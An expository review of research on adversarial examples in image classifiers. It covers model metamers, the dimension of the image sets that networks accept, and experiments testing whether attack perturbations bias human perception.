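Peculiarities of individual networks account for much of the result. Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers, and the metamers they recognised best were also the ones people recognised best. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) therefore matched late layers of several convolutional networks at once in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. The resulting images seemed much more natural when assessed with other models and computed image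 scores, but the improvement still needs to be tested on people.

### What training changes

Some obvious remedies do not work. Feather and colleagues found that networks trained without category labels also had unrecognisable late-layer metamers. So did networks trained on pictures with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, as people do. Similarly, Borji found that a vision transformer, a type of network thought to favour shape, recognised fewer of the attacked images than a second convolutional network, even after allowing for the transformer's lower accuracy on clean images.

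People recognised more metamers from every adversarially trained network than from its conventionally trained counterpart. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Even with adversarial training, people recognised metamers from the networks' late layers less often than ordinary photographs.

Borji reports that adversarial training gave no protection against the reversed attack. A network that classified 45% of images correctly under PGD kept its original answer on every image at the largest change. Across the defences Borji tested on CIFAR-10, accuracy under small attacks had almost no correlation (−0.02) with resistance to the reversed attack.

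The two findings are compatible because they are about different things. Borji's success rate is how often the model keeps its answer, so it would be 100% even if people still recognised every image. Attacks on robust networks often change features that people use, so a search that makes such a network more confident in "dog" may well add something dog-like to the picture. Researchers would have to test images made on both the robust network and an ordinary one with people to find out whether adversarial training narrows the gap.

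More robust networks do not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between adversarial robustness and human recognition of last-layer metamers, but most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. With so few networks, that result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a correlation of about 0.6.

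One modified version of AlexNet, an older image classifier, smooths its internal signals before reducing their resolution, and another begins with filters modelled on the visual cortex. The two were equally robust to attacks, yet people found the smoothing network's metamers much easier to recognise, mainly at the middle layers.

### How large is the set of images a model accepts?

Metamers and reversed attacks show that unrecognisable images with confident labels exist. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much of the space of possible images they occupy. For each category c, they define the network's perceptual manifold as every image that the network assigns to c with a probability above 0.9:

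{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of pixel values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise, adjust it to raise the probability of c, and stop when the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times and estimate the dimension of the resulting cloud of images in two ways.

One estimate, the participation ratio, counts the directions in which the images vary substantially:

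(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance along one of the cloud's main axes. Three axes with variances of 1, 1 and 0 give a ratio of 2, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.4 because most of the variance lies along one axis.

The other estimate compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a space of many dimensions, the two distances are almost equal. Their median ratio in d dimensions is 2^(1/d), which is 1.035 for 20 dimensions and 1.0014 for 500. This method needs an enormous number of samples when the dimension is high, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

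| Set of images | Pixel values | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one category | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Conventional CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Photographs of one type of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP, matching a description of such a scene | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |
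| Conventional ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |

Samples from the conventional networks look like noise. CLIP's figures were about the same for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". The threshold for the CLIP set was a similarity score of 0.6. Ordinary photographs score about 0.3 against a simple description, so the set excludes most real photographs of the thing described.

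Salvatore and colleagues tested no human participants. They use collections of natural photographs to stand in for the images people would assign to a category, but people also recognise drawings, damaged pictures and objects against strange backgrounds. Suppose someone shrinks every ImageNet photograph of a cat to a quarter of the frame and fills the rest with fresh random noise of similar variance. People would still see cats, but the participation ratio would rise from about 20 to about 320. That is still far below 130,000, so the mismatch for conventional networks is real. The true gap is harder to judge for robust networks, whose figures are much lower.

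### Does high dimension explain adversarial examples?

Salvatore and colleagues argue that small perturbations can fool a network because the set of images it assigns to a class has such a high dimension. If the set of images that a network calls "cat" extends in nearly every direction, it fills so much of the space that any photograph of a dog must lie close to it, and a small perturbation is enough to make the network call the dog a cat. On this account, making a network robust requires lowering the dimension of these sets.

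They illustrate the argument with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among the D-dimensional images. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's half-axes. With D at 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small. It falls to about 50 in their simulation when d equals D, while two random images are about 512 apart.

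As predicted, among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets that lay further from random starting images. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. ImageNet networks showed the same trends. On CIFAR-10, the distances changed little when the search started from natural photographs instead of noise.

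However, the formula also shows that high dimension alone does not make the set close. If d is 3,072 but R is only 1, the squared distance is still about 468. A set can extend in every direction and still be tiny, and the participation ratio does not reflect this because it stays the same when the whole cloud shrinks. Similarly, volume grows exponentially with dimension only if the set is wide enough. A cube with sides of 0.5 has a volume of 0.5ᵈ, which shrinks as d increases. Even the squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times what the standard CIFAR-10 budget allows.

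The sampling method raises a more serious doubt, because it partly creates the link between dimension and distance. When every noise image is very close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat, the search stops almost at once, and the samples are still nearly pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or 3,063, close to the 3,060 reported for the conventional network. For such a network, the high dimension may be a result of the short distance rather than the reason for it.

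The fixed threshold of 0.9 adds to the problem. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident in test images they classify correctly, while conventional ones often exceed 95%. A robust network therefore has to be unusually confident to reach the threshold, and this alone could make its set look smaller and more distant. Setting the threshold at each network's typical confidence on real photographs would remove this difference.

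An earlier study with two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite relationship. The researchers searched random flat slices of the image space for images that a network classified with high confidence. The fewer dimensions a slice needs before it reliably contains such an image, the higher the dimension of the set of these images. By this measure, networks that were more robust to random noise and other image corruptions had higher-dimensional sets, as did wider networks and those trained on more data. Combining several networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

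Fort and colleagues measured a different kind of robustness and defined dimension differently, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Together, though, they show that lower dimension does not always mean a more robust network. Applying both measures to the same 18 networks would show whether the definition or the type of robustness explains the disagreement. A stronger test of whether lower dimension causes robustness would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional sets, without adversarial training, and see whether they resist attacks.

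Salvatore and colleagues also suggest that low dimension brings a network closer to human perception. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, they could recognise samples for horse, dog and deer, whose participation ratios were between 80 and 140. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ran from about 1,400 to 3,000 and they could recognise none of the samples. The researchers judged only a few images themselves, and they knew the categories. A forced-choice test like that of Feather and colleagues, with samples from every category and network, would show whether dimension is a better predictor of human recognition than robust accuracy.

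## Testing whether attacks sway people towards the model's error

People who can't say what a fooling image shows may still find the network's label more fitting than another. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told online participants that a machine sometimes gave surprising answers about pictures, and asked them to guess those answers. Four of the eight experiments used 48 of the regular patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool a network, such as a round golden blob that the network labeled a bagel. In every experiment, more than 80% of participants matched the machine's answers more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can intuitively predict machine errors better than researchers had assumed.

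Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as mean agreement, the average share of images on which participants chose the machine's label. The table compares the two measures.

| Experiment | Task | People above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| 2 | Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
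| 3a | Patterns: guess the machine's answer from 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 3b | Patterns: say what the image is, from 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 4 | Images like television static: match a label to one of eight | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| 5 | Altered digits: guess the machine's answer from nine | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| 6 | Photographs with a noisy patch: machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
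| 7 | 3D objects with an altered texture: machine's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

### How 88% and 10% describe the same answers

The 88% in Experiment 3a counts participants as agreeing with the machine if they matched it on only one or two of 48 images, so random guessing would produce 45%. If every participant had a 10% chance of matching on each image, the figure would be about 98%. The measure is already near its maximum at that level, so it cannot distinguish weak agreement from strong. None of the 335 participants in Experiments 3a and 3b matched the machine on even half of the images.

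Firestone defended the count in a signed review, which the journal published alongside the paper by Dujmović and colleagues. He argued that if 95% of people on a diet lose some weight, nobody can call the diet totally ineffective, however little they lose. He was disputing the claim by Nguyen and colleagues that some fooling images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", which even weak agreement refutes if it is widespread. He added that the 48-label task was meant to be difficult, and that participants often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read every label.

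This is a fair defence of the narrow claim, and Dujmović and colleagues accept that the count is a reasonable test of whether agreement exceeds chance. But Zhou and Firestone opened their paper by asking whether the human mind resembles the machines that mirror its performance. Answering that question requires knowing how strong the agreement is, and 10% is weak.

The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) used a third measure, counting only people whose own agreement was significantly above chance. This lowered the figure in Experiment 3a from 88% to 47%. Under this stricter standard, a participant needed at least four matches, which only about 2% of people would reach by guessing, so 47% is still strong evidence of some agreement. Firestone made the same point about a similar count in a draft by Dujmović and colleagues.

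Unlike mean agreement, the share of people with individually significant results also depends on the length of the test. In Experiment 4, only 8% of people reached significance, but each had just eight trials and needed at least five matches.

The post's more useful finding is that when participants had to name a digit other than the obvious one for the altered digits, most answered "8" whatever the attack's target was. If the attacks aimed at each digit equally often, this habit alone would produce roughly chance agreement with the targets, so it may not explain the rise from 11% to 16%, but it does show that most answers had little to do with the attack.

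### How the answer options change the result

Zhou and Firestone had found that agreement fell from 74% to 62% when the alternative was the machine's second choice instead of a random label. Dujmović and colleagues used even harder alternatives in a four-option test. Agreement was 49.8% when the other options were random labels but only 28.5% when they were similar-looking objects (chance is 25%). One of the ten patterns, which the network called a volcano, contained a fluorescent orange curve, and its similar-looking alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

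We can roughly interpret these figures by supposing that people rule out the labels that clearly don't fit and guess among the rest. Agreement would then be one divided by the number of labels left. With four labels to choose from, people behave as if two remain when the alternatives are random, and as if three and a half remain when the alternatives are similar-looking. The 10% agreement in Experiment 3a corresponds to about ten labels left out of 48. People can tell that an orange curve is not a penguin, but not that it is a volcano rather than a lamp. The network, by contrast, was over 99% confident in "volcano" with all thousand ImageNet labels available.

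Both sides accept that participants were making educated guesses from features such as colour. Firestone objected that Dujmović and colleagues had picked the competing labels by eye, which made it likely that other people would find them competitive too. He also pointed out that agreement stayed slightly but significantly above 25%. His objection to the labels has some force, but random labels are no more neutral, since most are easy to reject. Reporting agreement under both conditions, as Dujmović and colleagues did, at least shows how much the choice of labels can change the result. A "cannot tell" option like the one Borji used would also show how many matches came from people who thought they saw something.

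The choice of images matters as much as the choice of labels. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of five fooling images for each category looked most and least like that category, then tested new participants on the best and worst images. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident in both. In another experiment, they used a gradient attack to make images that looked like static and asked people which of three contained a given object. People performed at chance overall and did not do significantly better on any single image.

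They also tested 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. With competing labels, two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time. The design made a large gap more likely. One of the researchers had removed any image that looked like a real member of its category, and the team had based the competing labels on what 20 other people said they saw, so participants who saw the same things would naturally choose those labels. When the alternatives were random labels, people agreed with the networks on the same images clearly more often than chance.

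### Brief glimpses of attacked photographs

A fooling image has no correct label, so people can judge it by little except the features that also determine the network's answer. An ordinary attack instead starts from a photograph with an obvious label. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see any sign of the target class in such images, even in a forced choice. Their example was a well-known picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after a faint perturbation.

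Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, looked for an influence on people by making the images harder to recognise. In a dimly lit laboratory, 38 people saw each photograph for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of noise patterns. They then chose between two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The attack used ten guide models to push each image towards the other category in its pair. The perturbation was visible to people, with an ℓ∞ limit of 32 on the 0–255 scale, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet.

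Any visible noise might cause errors in such a short time, so the experiment needed a control. Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped version has the same norm, the same range of values and much the same texture, but its pixels no longer line up with the picture, which makes the attack ineffective. On two networks that were not used to build the perturbations, the original attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

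People made more mistakes on the attacked images than on the flipped controls. This was true of 22 of the 35 people who did the cat-and-dog task, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. Veerabadran and colleagues, who report the same data as their Experiment 1, give a 95% interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the average difference in error rate. That interval may be a little too narrow, because the test appears to treat 91 scores from 38 people as independent. Since the data are the same, the two papers provide evidence from only one brief-viewing experiment.

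The flipped control can't rule out that the perturbation simply hides part of the animal. A perturbation designed for a particular photograph may cover the dog's muzzle, while its flipped copy lands on the carpet. People would then make more mistakes on the attacked image because they couldn't see the dog. With only two options, every mistake looks like a shift towards the attacker's target, even if the person didn't see a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task with 50 people and no time limit, error rates were still 13.5% for attacked images and 8.9% for controls, and they concede that hidden detail could explain part of the original effect.

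Elsayed and colleagues had partly answered this objection with a condition in which both options were wrong. For example, they pushed a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog" or "cat" and made people choose between the two. Covering up the aeroplane would give people no reason to prefer either answer. In all three tasks, people chose the attacker's target significantly more than half the time, though the bias was reliable only when they answered quickly. However, this condition used an even larger budget of 40 and again showed the images only briefly, so it left open whether a faint perturbation could influence someone who had time to look.

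### Comparing two versions with no time limit

To test whether attacks sway people towards the model's error, Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two altered copies of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given category, rather than asking what the photograph showed. The copies stayed on the screen until the participant answered. Because both showed the same object, participants could not use the object to choose between them. The ℓ∞ budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 scale, and the smallest is half the usual ImageNet budget.

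Three experiments used this method, each with nearly 400 online participants divided among four categories or pairs of categories. Each participant completed 96 real trials and eight easy ones to screen out people who weren't paying attention. An easy trial might, for example, ask which of two unaltered images, one of a cat and one of a dog, was more cat-like.

| Experiment | The two images | Question | People | Choices above 50% (95% interval) |
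|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat, altered to look more like a cat to the networks, and the same cat altered to look less like one | Which is more cat-like? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | An omelette pushed towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | An omelette pushed towards "cat", and the same omelette pushed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks: which is more truck-like? | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

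In all three experiments, people chose more often than chance the image that the attack predicted, and this held for every category tested. The intervals pool all four budgets, and the bias grew with the budget. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge a possible flaw in each experiment.

The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural one, but people might choose one copy of the cat as more cat-like simply because the attack sharpened it and blurred the other. Adversarial structure would not be needed to explain that choice. Experiments 3 and 4 remove this explanation because the photograph does not show a cat, and sharpening a photograph of an omelette, for example, would make it look more like an omelette rather than more like a cat.

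Experiment 3 matches the perturbations in the attacked and control images. The mirrored control is stricter than the upside-down one because the left and right halves of a photograph usually resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. A mirrored cat also looks like a cat, so a faint cat shape in the perturbation alone would appear in both images and give people no reason to prefer either. But matched perturbations can differ in visibility once they are added to a picture, and the attacked images did look more distorted than the controls. People might therefore have picked the odder image, though a separate control experiment indicated that they had not.

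Experiment 4 deals with distortion more directly, because people answer two opposite questions about the same kind of pair. Suppose they ignore the question and choose the copy pushed towards "cat" 60% of the time because it looks stranger. They agree with the attack on 60% of the cat questions but only 40% of the truck questions, which averages 50%. The average can rise above 50% only if their answers change with the question. The remaining weakness is that asking which of two omelettes looks more like a cat makes little sense, and participants may have interpreted the question differently. That would mostly add noise and pull the result towards 50%, so it explains a bias poorly. Experiment 2, which used an ordinary question, also shows a bias.

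These controls don't show whether participants were perceiving a hint of a cat or working out an answer. Participants were asked for their own judgement but also told that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's. At a budget of 16, a careful participant might notice something like an ear and choose accordingly, as people did with the fooling images. Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that conspicuous perturbations had more influence than inconspicuous ones. A later summary, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. This makes deliberate reasoning less likely at the smallest budget, though a visibility test on the same images would be better evidence.

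### How large the effect is

In Experiment 4, at a budget of 2, people made the choice the attack predicted on about 52% of trials. A network not used to build the attack did so on 85.3%. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.07 for people and 1.48 for the network on the sensitivity scale for two-option tasks. Inattention explains very little of the gap, because if people had guessed on a tenth of the trials, their rate on the others would have been only 52.2%.

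No participant could have detected such a bias in their own answers. If each budget had an equal share of the trials, a participant saw 24 pairs at a budget of 2 and chose as predicted on about 12.5 of them, instead of the 12 expected by chance. Guessing typically varies by two or three answers either way over 24 trials. The bias is visible only when the answers of all 389 people at that budget are combined. There are about 9,300 of these, well over the 4,900 in the earlier sample-size calculation. The bias appeared at this budget in all three experiments, with corrected p-values of 0.002 or less, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

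People and networks also agreed somewhat about which images were most persuasive. Across images, the correlation between people's bias and that of an independent network was 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in Experiments 2, 3 and 4. These figures are hard to interpret because they may be distorted in both directions. Only about 25 people judged each image at each budget, which leaves an error of roughly 10 percentage points per image and lowers the correlation. But the calculation also pools all four budgets, which would raise the correlation if larger perturbations sway both people and networks more. Calculating it separately for each budget would remove the effect of pooling.

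The type of guide model made some difference. In Experiment 5, both images in each pair were perturbed towards the same category at a budget of 16. One perturbation came from convolutional networks and the other from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. People chose the self-attention version about 60% to 63% of the time. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose the image whose perturbation had stronger edges. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest this could mean that self-attention networks represent shape more as people do. However, participants may simply have preferred the image with more visible structure. Experiment 5 cannot rule this out because participants never had to answer an opposite question, as those in Experiment 4 did. When a version of Experiment 4 tested the two types of network separately,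 the rates were 52.5% and 51.5%, and the difference was not significant.

Elsayed and colleagues suspected that their attack worked on people partly because they placed a layer in front of each network to imitate the eye's blurring, but Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliable benefit from this layer. Robust guide models matter far more. Gaziv et al. (2023), in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, used them to build small perturbations that strongly changed the categories people saw.

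### Why people can be biased and still name the image correctly

Veerabadran and colleagues also asked people to classify attacked images shown one at a time. Even at a budget of 16, people made relatively few errors, and Elsayed and Mozer stress that people still see the original object clearly. People could still show a reliable bias when comparing two copies of an image, because that comparison and naming the object depend on different quantities.

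A simple model with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a photograph of a vase gives the viewer some evidence for "vase" and much less for "cat", and that each amount varies randomly from one look to the next with a standard deviation of 1. An attack raises the average evidence for "cat" by 0.07. When people compare the attacked copy with an equally altered control, the evidence for "vase" is the same on both sides and drops out. The chance that the attacked copy seems more cat-like is

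Φ(0.07 / √2) ≈ 52%

where Φ is the reverse of z and converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. The √2 appears because the comparison combines two random amounts.

To name the object, the viewer compares "vase" with "cat" in a single image. If "vase" leads by 5 on average, the chance of answering "cat" is Φ(−5/√2), or about 2.0 in 10,000. The attack reduces the lead to 4.93 and raises the chance to about 2.5 in 10,000. A naming experiment would need roughly two million answers for each version of the image to detect this increase, whereas the image-comparison experiment needs a few thousand.

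The same model explains the attack's effect during brief glimpses. If a 63-millisecond view cuts the lead to 1.5, the attack raises errors from 14.4% to 15.6%, a small change but one that a large study could detect. For a network, the attack reverses the lead, so the network gives the image a different name.

### Replications and extensions

No other group appears to have published a direct replication of the result at a budget of 2. The three experiments that found it support one another, but one team ran all three, using one family of guide models and similar online participants. The participants' answers are public, so others can check the analysis, but testing the effect itself would require new participants and newly made images.

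Recent studies have instead extended the idea to images that fall between categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks disagreed. One network might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people chose between those two labels, with ten judging each picture. The four networks used to make the pictures predicted individual answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, compared with 85.0% to 86.8% for the majority view of the other participants.

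The networks' average in that comparison had to be 50%, because whichever label a person chose, exactly one of the two disagreeing networks matched it. But none of the four networks did noticeably better than the others, and people agreed well with each other about pictures on which the networks disagreed. A fairer estimate of the gap comes from 17 other robust networks that had no role in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. People and robust networks therefore often agree, but when two such networks disagree, neither reliably predicts people's answers.

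*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) examines differences between people. It generates digits and natural images near a network's decision boundaries, where viewers often disagree, and then adjusts the network to predict their choices. For natural images, training on a group's answers raised accuracy by about 4%, and further training on one person's answers added about 2%. It then uses the adjusted networks to generate images meant to steer particular people towards different answers. These images are ambiguous by design, so steering people with them would not show that a faint perturbation can sway someone looking at a clear photograph.

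Both Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person seem less trustworthy, but neither study tested it. Their participants judged visible categories such as "cat", and in the experiments with small budgets they compared two copies of one picture, whereas a newspaper reader would see only one. A test would show each person one version and ask for a rating. If the effect were again 0.07 standard deviations, a study of one photograph would need about 3,200 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting it.

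## Comparing models by how their attacks affect people

Perturbations from ordinary networks bias people's choices only slightly, but perturbations from adversarially trained networks can change what people see. People's responses are therefore a useful test of guide models. A perturbation that changes a model's answer should tend to change people's answers too if the model relies on the same features they do, but people should still see the original object if the model relies on features they ignore.

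### The procedure

For each model in the comparison, researchers:

1. train it twice, with the same architecture and images but different random starting weights, so that one network can serve as the guide and the other as a copy
2. compute perturbations on the guide at a range of budgets
3. show the perturbed images to the copy and to people, who choose from the same categories
4. plot the share of answers that differ from the original label against the budget, which gives one psychometric curve for the copy and one for people.

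Suppose an ℓ2 budget of 10 changes half of the copy's answers and a budget of 20 changes half of people's, a twofold gap. If a budget of 2 changes half the answers of another model's copy, while even a budget of 30 hardly changes people's answers, the gap is at least fifteenfold, and that model is a worse guide to human vision.

A good guide must produce perturbations that change people's answers, as well as a small gap between the curves. An attack on a classifier that gives every image the same label has no gradient to follow and would not affect people, so both curves would be flat and match perfectly.

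### Changing what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo first reported the main experiment of this kind in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They used four versions of a ResNet-50 to guide the perturbations, one with conventional training and three with adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The photographs came from nine broad ImageNet categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. For each photograph, they used PGD to build an untargeted perturbation and eight targeted ones, one for each of the other categories.

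They focused on budgets up to 30 because random perturbations of that size do not stop people from recognising an object. That is ten times the ℓ2 budget of 3 used in standard ImageNet tests, but much smaller than the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs.

The 119 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no noise pattern before or after it, and then had unlimited time to choose a category. Each session included ten very easy trials with a blue circle or triangle, which the researchers used to correct for lapses.

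Perturbations from the conventional network barely affected people, even at a budget of 30. At the same budget, perturbations from the network trained at 3 changed about 90% of people's answers.

Some of those answers may have changed because the object was no longer recognisable, since participants could not say they were unsure. But this can't explain the results for targeted perturbations. At a budget of 30, people chose the target category 60% of the time, whereas guessing among nine categories would produce about 11%. Gaziv and colleagues also blended in real photographs of the target category at the same budgets, which did not make people choose the target more often.

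The effect was similar at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on a very short glimpse. It also appeared with images outside the original set of photographs. People chose the target 51% of the time when the researchers started from pictures of the same animals from other sources, 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% for images of pure noise.

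Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes from one category to another "wormholes". Tramèr and colleagues had already shown that such routes exist by turning an image of a goldfinch into one of a pineapple. Gaziv and colleagues went further by using a robust network to find them automatically, often towards a category chosen beforehand. Once most people see the target category, the altered image is no longer a valid adversarial example.

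### Why the comparison needs a copy

Comparing people with the guide itself would put the guide at an unfair disadvantage, because the attack exploits accidents of that network's training, while people face only a transferred attack. The copy also faces only a transferred attack, since it has the same architecture and training images as the guide but a different random starting point.

In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations transferred better between robust networks than between conventional ones. To change the same share of answers, perturbations had to be about twice as large for people as for the robust copy. The gap was much wider for the conventional network, because its copy was very sensitive to perturbations that hardly affected people.

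The copy is as similar to the guide as another network can be, and that similarity may explain part of the factor of two. Testing a robust network with a different architecture would show how much. If that network also needed twice the perturbation, people would differ from the guide no more than it does.

There is some reason to expect this. Reznik and colleagues designed ambiguous pictures to make robust networks disagree. On these pictures, 17 robust networks agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with people. The result may not hold for other pictures.

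### How much adversarial training is best

The strength of adversarial training made a large difference. Perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 1 affected people less than those from the network trained at 3, and the answers given by the first network's copy matched people's answers less closely. Training at 10 did not clearly improve the match over training at 3, and perturbations from the network trained at 10 changed fewer of people's answers at any given perturbation budget.

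A plausible explanation is that weak training leaves a network sensitive to patterns that people ignore, so the attack wastes much of its budget on those patterns. Very strong training may make the network ignore subtle features that people use. The experiment did not test this explanation, and three training budgets are too few to find the best one.

Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks from networks trained with an ℓ∞ budget were significantly less effective at pushing people towards a chosen category than attacks from those trained with an ℓ2 budget. This limits what their results imply about leaderboard models, many of which are trained with ℓ∞ budgets. They also tested only one architecture, ResNet-50.

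If a robust network's gradients point to features that people use, reversing the direction of an attack should make objects easier to recognise. *L-WISE* (2024) confirmed this with perturbations that raised a robust network's score for the correct category. The improvement is useful evidence because the perturbations could not have caused it by hiding part of the object. The network's score on a photograph also strongly predicted how often people would misclassify it.

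*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) extends the approach to models that predict activity in particular brain regions. Changing the predictions of robust models took larger perturbations, which added meaningful content that fit the region's known function. Perturbations from standard models looked like noise. The images are meant for later experiments with people, which will need to test whether brain activity changes as predicted.

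### Scoring where an attack falls

*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) scored attacks on 283 networks using data that people had already provided, because collecting new answers for hundreds of models would be expensive. The data came from an earlier project called ClickMe, in which participants highlighted the parts of ImageNet photographs that help identify the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. Their highlights produced an importance map for each photograph.

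Linsley and colleagues took 1,000 of these photographs, each from a different category, and used PGD to search for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed each network's answer. They then gave the network two scores:

- **Perturbation tolerance** is the average size of the perturbation needed.
- **Adversarial alignment** is the average Spearman correlation between the perturbation and the importance map. It is positive if the attack makes its largest changes where people find the most useful features, and negative if it mostly changes other parts of the picture.

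Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tolerated larger perturbations (a correlation of 0.70) but had lower adversarial alignment (−0.53). For example, a convolutional network with 79.0% accuracy had an alignment of 0.38, while a very large vision transformer with 89.6% accuracy had an alignment of −0.15. That transformer was about as tolerant as ResNets with adversarial training. Most networks had either high tolerance or fairly good alignment, but not both.

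Linsley and colleagues argue that a robust model should score well on both measures. An attack on such a model would have to damage the features that people use, so people would notice the damage or make the same mistake.

However, the alignment score measures only where the attack changes the picture, and no participant saw the attacked images. An attack that covered a monkey's face with faint static would score well even if everyone still saw a monkey. Gaziv and colleagues' procedure would detect this, because people's answers would stay the same.

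The tolerance scores also come from a weak attack with only three PGD steps, which may miss smaller perturbations that would have worked. If it misses more of them on the most accurate networks, the scores overstate those networks' tolerance. Linsley and colleagues found a similar pattern with ℓ∞ attacks and in a very small test of a slower, more effective attack, so the attack's weakness is less likely to explain the whole trend.

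Their results suggest that larger models and datasets may bring some robustness without adversarial training. But *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that, across models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, robustness grew only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so going from one billion images to ten billion helps no more than going from ten million to a hundred million.

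### Are human-like models harder to attack?

Attacks on robust models can affect people strongly, but a model with more human-like vision is not necessarily harder to attack. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) looked for a relationship between human-like vision and robustness across existing models. The later workshop version covers 144 models and 105 tests from Brain-Score. Neural tests compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual system, behavioural tests compare its choices with people's, and engineering tests mostly measure accuracy on difficult or distorted images.

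For each model, Hoak and colleagues averaged the scores within these three groups and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The table shows R², the share of the variation in robust accuracy across models that each average explains.

| Average score | ℓ∞ budget 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

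The relationships are weak. Even the 9.4% for neural tests corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.31, and none of the three is statistically significant at 1/255. The first version of the study, which used 118 models and 106 tests, reported higher maximums of 13%, 7.1% and 27%. The drop suggests that the results depend considerably on which models are included.

The fall from left to right in the table may be partly a floor effect. Hoak and colleagues chose budgets well below the usual 4/255 to keep the models' robust accuracies spread out. As the budget grows, more models fail on nearly every image, which leaves fewer differences for any score to explain.

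Some individual tests predicted robustness much better than the averages. At the largest budget, the best neural predictor was how closely a model matched the responses of V2, an early visual area, to natural-looking textures. Robust models also tended to do well on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin, which people almost always classify by shape. These findings are compatible because a model can respond to textures much as V2 does and still rely on shape to name the object.

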